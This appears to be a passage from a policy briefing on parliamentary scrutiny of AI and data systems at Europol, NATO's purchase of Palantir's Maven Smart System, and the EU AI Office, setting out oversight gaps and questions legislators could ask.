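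Even so, both missed problems or failed to get them fixed. In spring 2026 journalists revealed that Europol had for years analysed large amounts of personal data in poorly controlled databases. The data included phone and bank records, some of them belonging to people not suspected of any crime. Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over Shadow IT* reports that some major flaws remained in 2026 despite several years of monitoring by the supervisor. According to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol shadow IT*, members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that logs were incomplete and that staff had in some cases bypassed the oversight mechanisms. Neither an inspector nor a member can reconstruct what happened from incomplete logs.

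On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing Europol's regulation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would make Europol a "technology and innovation hub" that supplies advanced tools to national police, so more AI functions would probably move there. The campaign group EDRi objects in *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* that Europol could start sensitive processing without the supervisor's approval if Europol judged the matter urgent or the supervisor took longer than two months.

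The 2022 reform already allows an urgency exception in exceptional cases, so the exception is less new than this suggests. The time limit may matter more. Wiewiórowski told the group in February that the supervisor has ten weeks to respond and has never missed that deadline. Under a two-month limit, Europol could start before a review that took the full ten weeks had finished.

The proposal would also repeal the regulation that sets out the scrutiny group's rights. A clerk should compare the new text with Article 51 line by line, checking above all that the annual information on AI projects is kept and covers tools Europol buys. The European Parliament can amend the text directly. National members have to work mainly through their own governments, as Europol's deputy director reminded them in February. The eight weeks in which national parliaments could object that the EU was taking on work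 better done nationally have passed.

### NATO's purchase of Maven

The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which buys and runs technology for the alliance, finalised its purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir on 25 March 2025 and announced it on 14 April in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The agency bought the system for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs NATO's military operations. The headquarters expected to start using it within 30 days. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

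The purchase took six months from the definition of the requirement. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина* that NATO negotiated directly with Palantir without a tender. There was therefore no public notice to alert parliaments, and they had no right to the 15 or 30 days' warning that Congress gets for large American arms sales. The contract was already 20 days old when it was announced.

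NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) describes the software as the alliance's first AI-enabled system for command and control in war. It suggests which forces to move, and commanders decide. In March 2026 a NATO admiral told Janes (2026) that the alliance was installing it in all its operational headquarters. The software reached full technical readiness on 22 June and can now run on NATO's classified network.

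Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, told Reuters in October that neither the company nor the US government could switch the system off remotely. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) notes that this is the company's assurance, not an independent technical finding. Palantir might still be able to withhold updates or staff. The system can run models from different companies, including Mistral and Meta, so its behaviour could change without a new purchase to report.

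Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because he found it unthinkable to give a private company's staff access to a national military database, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. But both countries still belong to the NATO command that uses it. Members of the Bundestag could therefore ask whether German data reach Palantir's software through NATO and, if so, who allowed it.

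### Who can question NATO

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly brings together nearly 300 members of the allies' parliaments, but it is separate from NATO, and the alliance's founding treaty does not mention it. It began in 1955 as a conference of interested members. The Assembly debates, publishes reports and adopts resolutions, to which the secretary general replies. It can't demand a contract, compel a general to attend or vote on NATO's money. An Assembly report on Maven could still be useful, because it would give 32 national delegations the same questions to raise in their own parliaments.

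The allies nominate the members of the International Board of Auditors for NATO, usually from national audit offices. The board checks the accounts of NATO bodies, including the agency that bought Maven, and whether those bodies followed the rules. It also examines whether some programmes work well. It reports to the North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat, and the Council decides which reports to publish. The board does not audit what national forces spend on connecting to Maven, and an audit of the accounts won't show whether the software's suggested targets are sound.

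That leaves national parliaments, which have a better claim than they may realise. Allies agree NATO's common budgets by consensus, and each has a representative on the board that supervises the agency. A defence minister can't plausibly answer that Maven is NATO's business. Members could ask the minister:

- which budget paid for the system, and how much of it came from this country
- what our representative on the supervisory board saw before the purchase, including any comparison with other suppliers
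- which national data the system receives, and whether we can withdraw them
- who approves a change of model inside it, and whether allies learn of it beforehand
- whether our officers at the headquarters may act on its suggestions, and under whose rules

The minister may refuse some answers under originator control, because NATO material belongs to all the allies. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for refusing the first two questions, which concern the government's own money and conduct. A committee can also ask its national audit office to raise Maven with NATO's board, since the allies' audit offices meet the board to discuss its work.

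### What moved to the EU AI Office

The clearest transfer of supervision is to the AI Office. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National regulators had never supervised these models, but they expected to supervise the systems that companies build on them.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus took part of that work away. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model, and it also has authority over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The change has applied since 2 August 2026. There are wide exceptions for AI in regulated products, certain high-risk uses, policing, borders, financial institutions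 and the courts.

National parliaments can therefore still rely on their own regulators to supervise many of the AI uses that worry them most, such as police software. Those regulators lose supervision of the assistants that millions of citizens use, because the companies that make these assistants usually train their own models.

Suppose an Irish member of parliament hears that such an assistant is giving constituents dangerous medical advice. If an Irish regulator were responsible, the member could ask the minister what the regulator had done, and a committee could summon the regulator's head. But the minister can truthfully reply that the Commission is responsible, and no national parliament can summon the Commission. National parliaments may write to the Commission, and it normally replies, but it faces no consequences for a poor answer.

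Under Article 88, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when they need help with their own work. Each government also has a representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission. The member could still ask the minister whether Ireland has made such a request, on what date, and what its representative has said about the assistant.

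### What the European Parliament gained

The AI Office has no scrutiny group of its own, and because it is part of the Commission, it has no separate director for the Parliament to discharge. Members therefore have to use their powers over the Commission as a whole.

| Power | Who can start it | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Any member | The Commission must answer, normally within six weeks | A vague answer counts |
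| Budget discharge | The whole Parliament, once a year | The Commission must supply the information that Parliament needs to judge its spending | One vote covers the whole Commission, long after the spending |
| Inquiry committee | A quarter of members (180 of 720) can request one | Investigates breaches of EU law and maladministration | Can't examine facts that are before a court |
| Censure | A tenth of members can propose it | The whole Commission resigns | Needs two-thirds of votes cast and a majority of all members |

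A company that the AI Office fines will probably sue, and the case may last years. During that time, the bar on investigating matters before a court would prevent an inquiry committee from examining the facts of the dispute, although these would be the best evidence of how the office works. Members could still investigate the office's staffing, its priorities and how long it takes to open a case. Ordinary committee hearings aren't subject to the same bar.

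Censure is too drastic for most purposes. A motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, which is 361, so 334 votes out of 500 would not be enough. No motion has ever passed, and few members would dismiss 27 commissioners over a poor investigation of a chatbot. The threat is more useful when an AI failure adds to a wider loss of confidence.

The practical tools for members of the European Parliament are questions and the discharge. In the discharge, they can attach requests to their approval, such as one about the number of AI Office staff who work on enforcement, and check a year later whether the Commission has complied. The Irish member of parliament could pass the medical complaint to an Irish member of the European Parliament, who could have a written answer in six weeks.

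### Whether joint scrutiny makes up for the loss

Critics argue that each of these transfers weakens democratic control. A national parliament can bring down a minister or cut a ministry's budget, and voters know whom to blame. Nobody can do the same to an agency that answers to 27 governments or an alliance that answers to 32. The argument is persuasive in NATO's case, because no joint body has the power to see Maven's contract or question the people who run it.

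Defenders of joint scrutiny reply that members see more together than any one parliament could. Wannes Bellaert, a researcher at Ghent University who studied the 2022 reform, concluded that Europol's overseers and transparency rules were generally enough to counter its wider discretion, according to an abstract. The facial recognition letter supports this view, since it gave every member figures that no national police force held. Smaller countries may benefit most. In November 2026 Cypriot members questioned Europol about exchanging personal data with Turkey and raised concerns with the data protection supervisor about storing data on people with no clear link to crime, according to Politis' *Europol*.

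The reply is convincing about what members can learn across borders, but less convincing about how they can use it. The scrutiny group could not make Europol improve the four-page report. The group also depends on busy members attending, and the Dutch parliament, one of the better documented participants, sent only officials to the February 2026 meeting in Cyprus.

The quality of joint scrutiny seems to depend less on the number of parliaments than on whether an independent inspector can inspect the system directly and report to members. Bellaert supports this view in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, written after the June 2026 proposal, which argues that the Commission wants to extend Europol's powers without fixing the existing shortcomings in its accountability. The European Parliament should therefore treat the supervisor's powers as the most important part of the new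 regulation, ahead of any new right for its own members to ask questions.

National parliaments can seek answers at both levels. A committee could ask its interior minister how often the country's police used a Europol tool, and put the same question to Europol through its delegation in the same month. If the ministry reports 400 uses and Europol's records show 900, the committee will have found a discrepancy that neither answer would have revealed alone.
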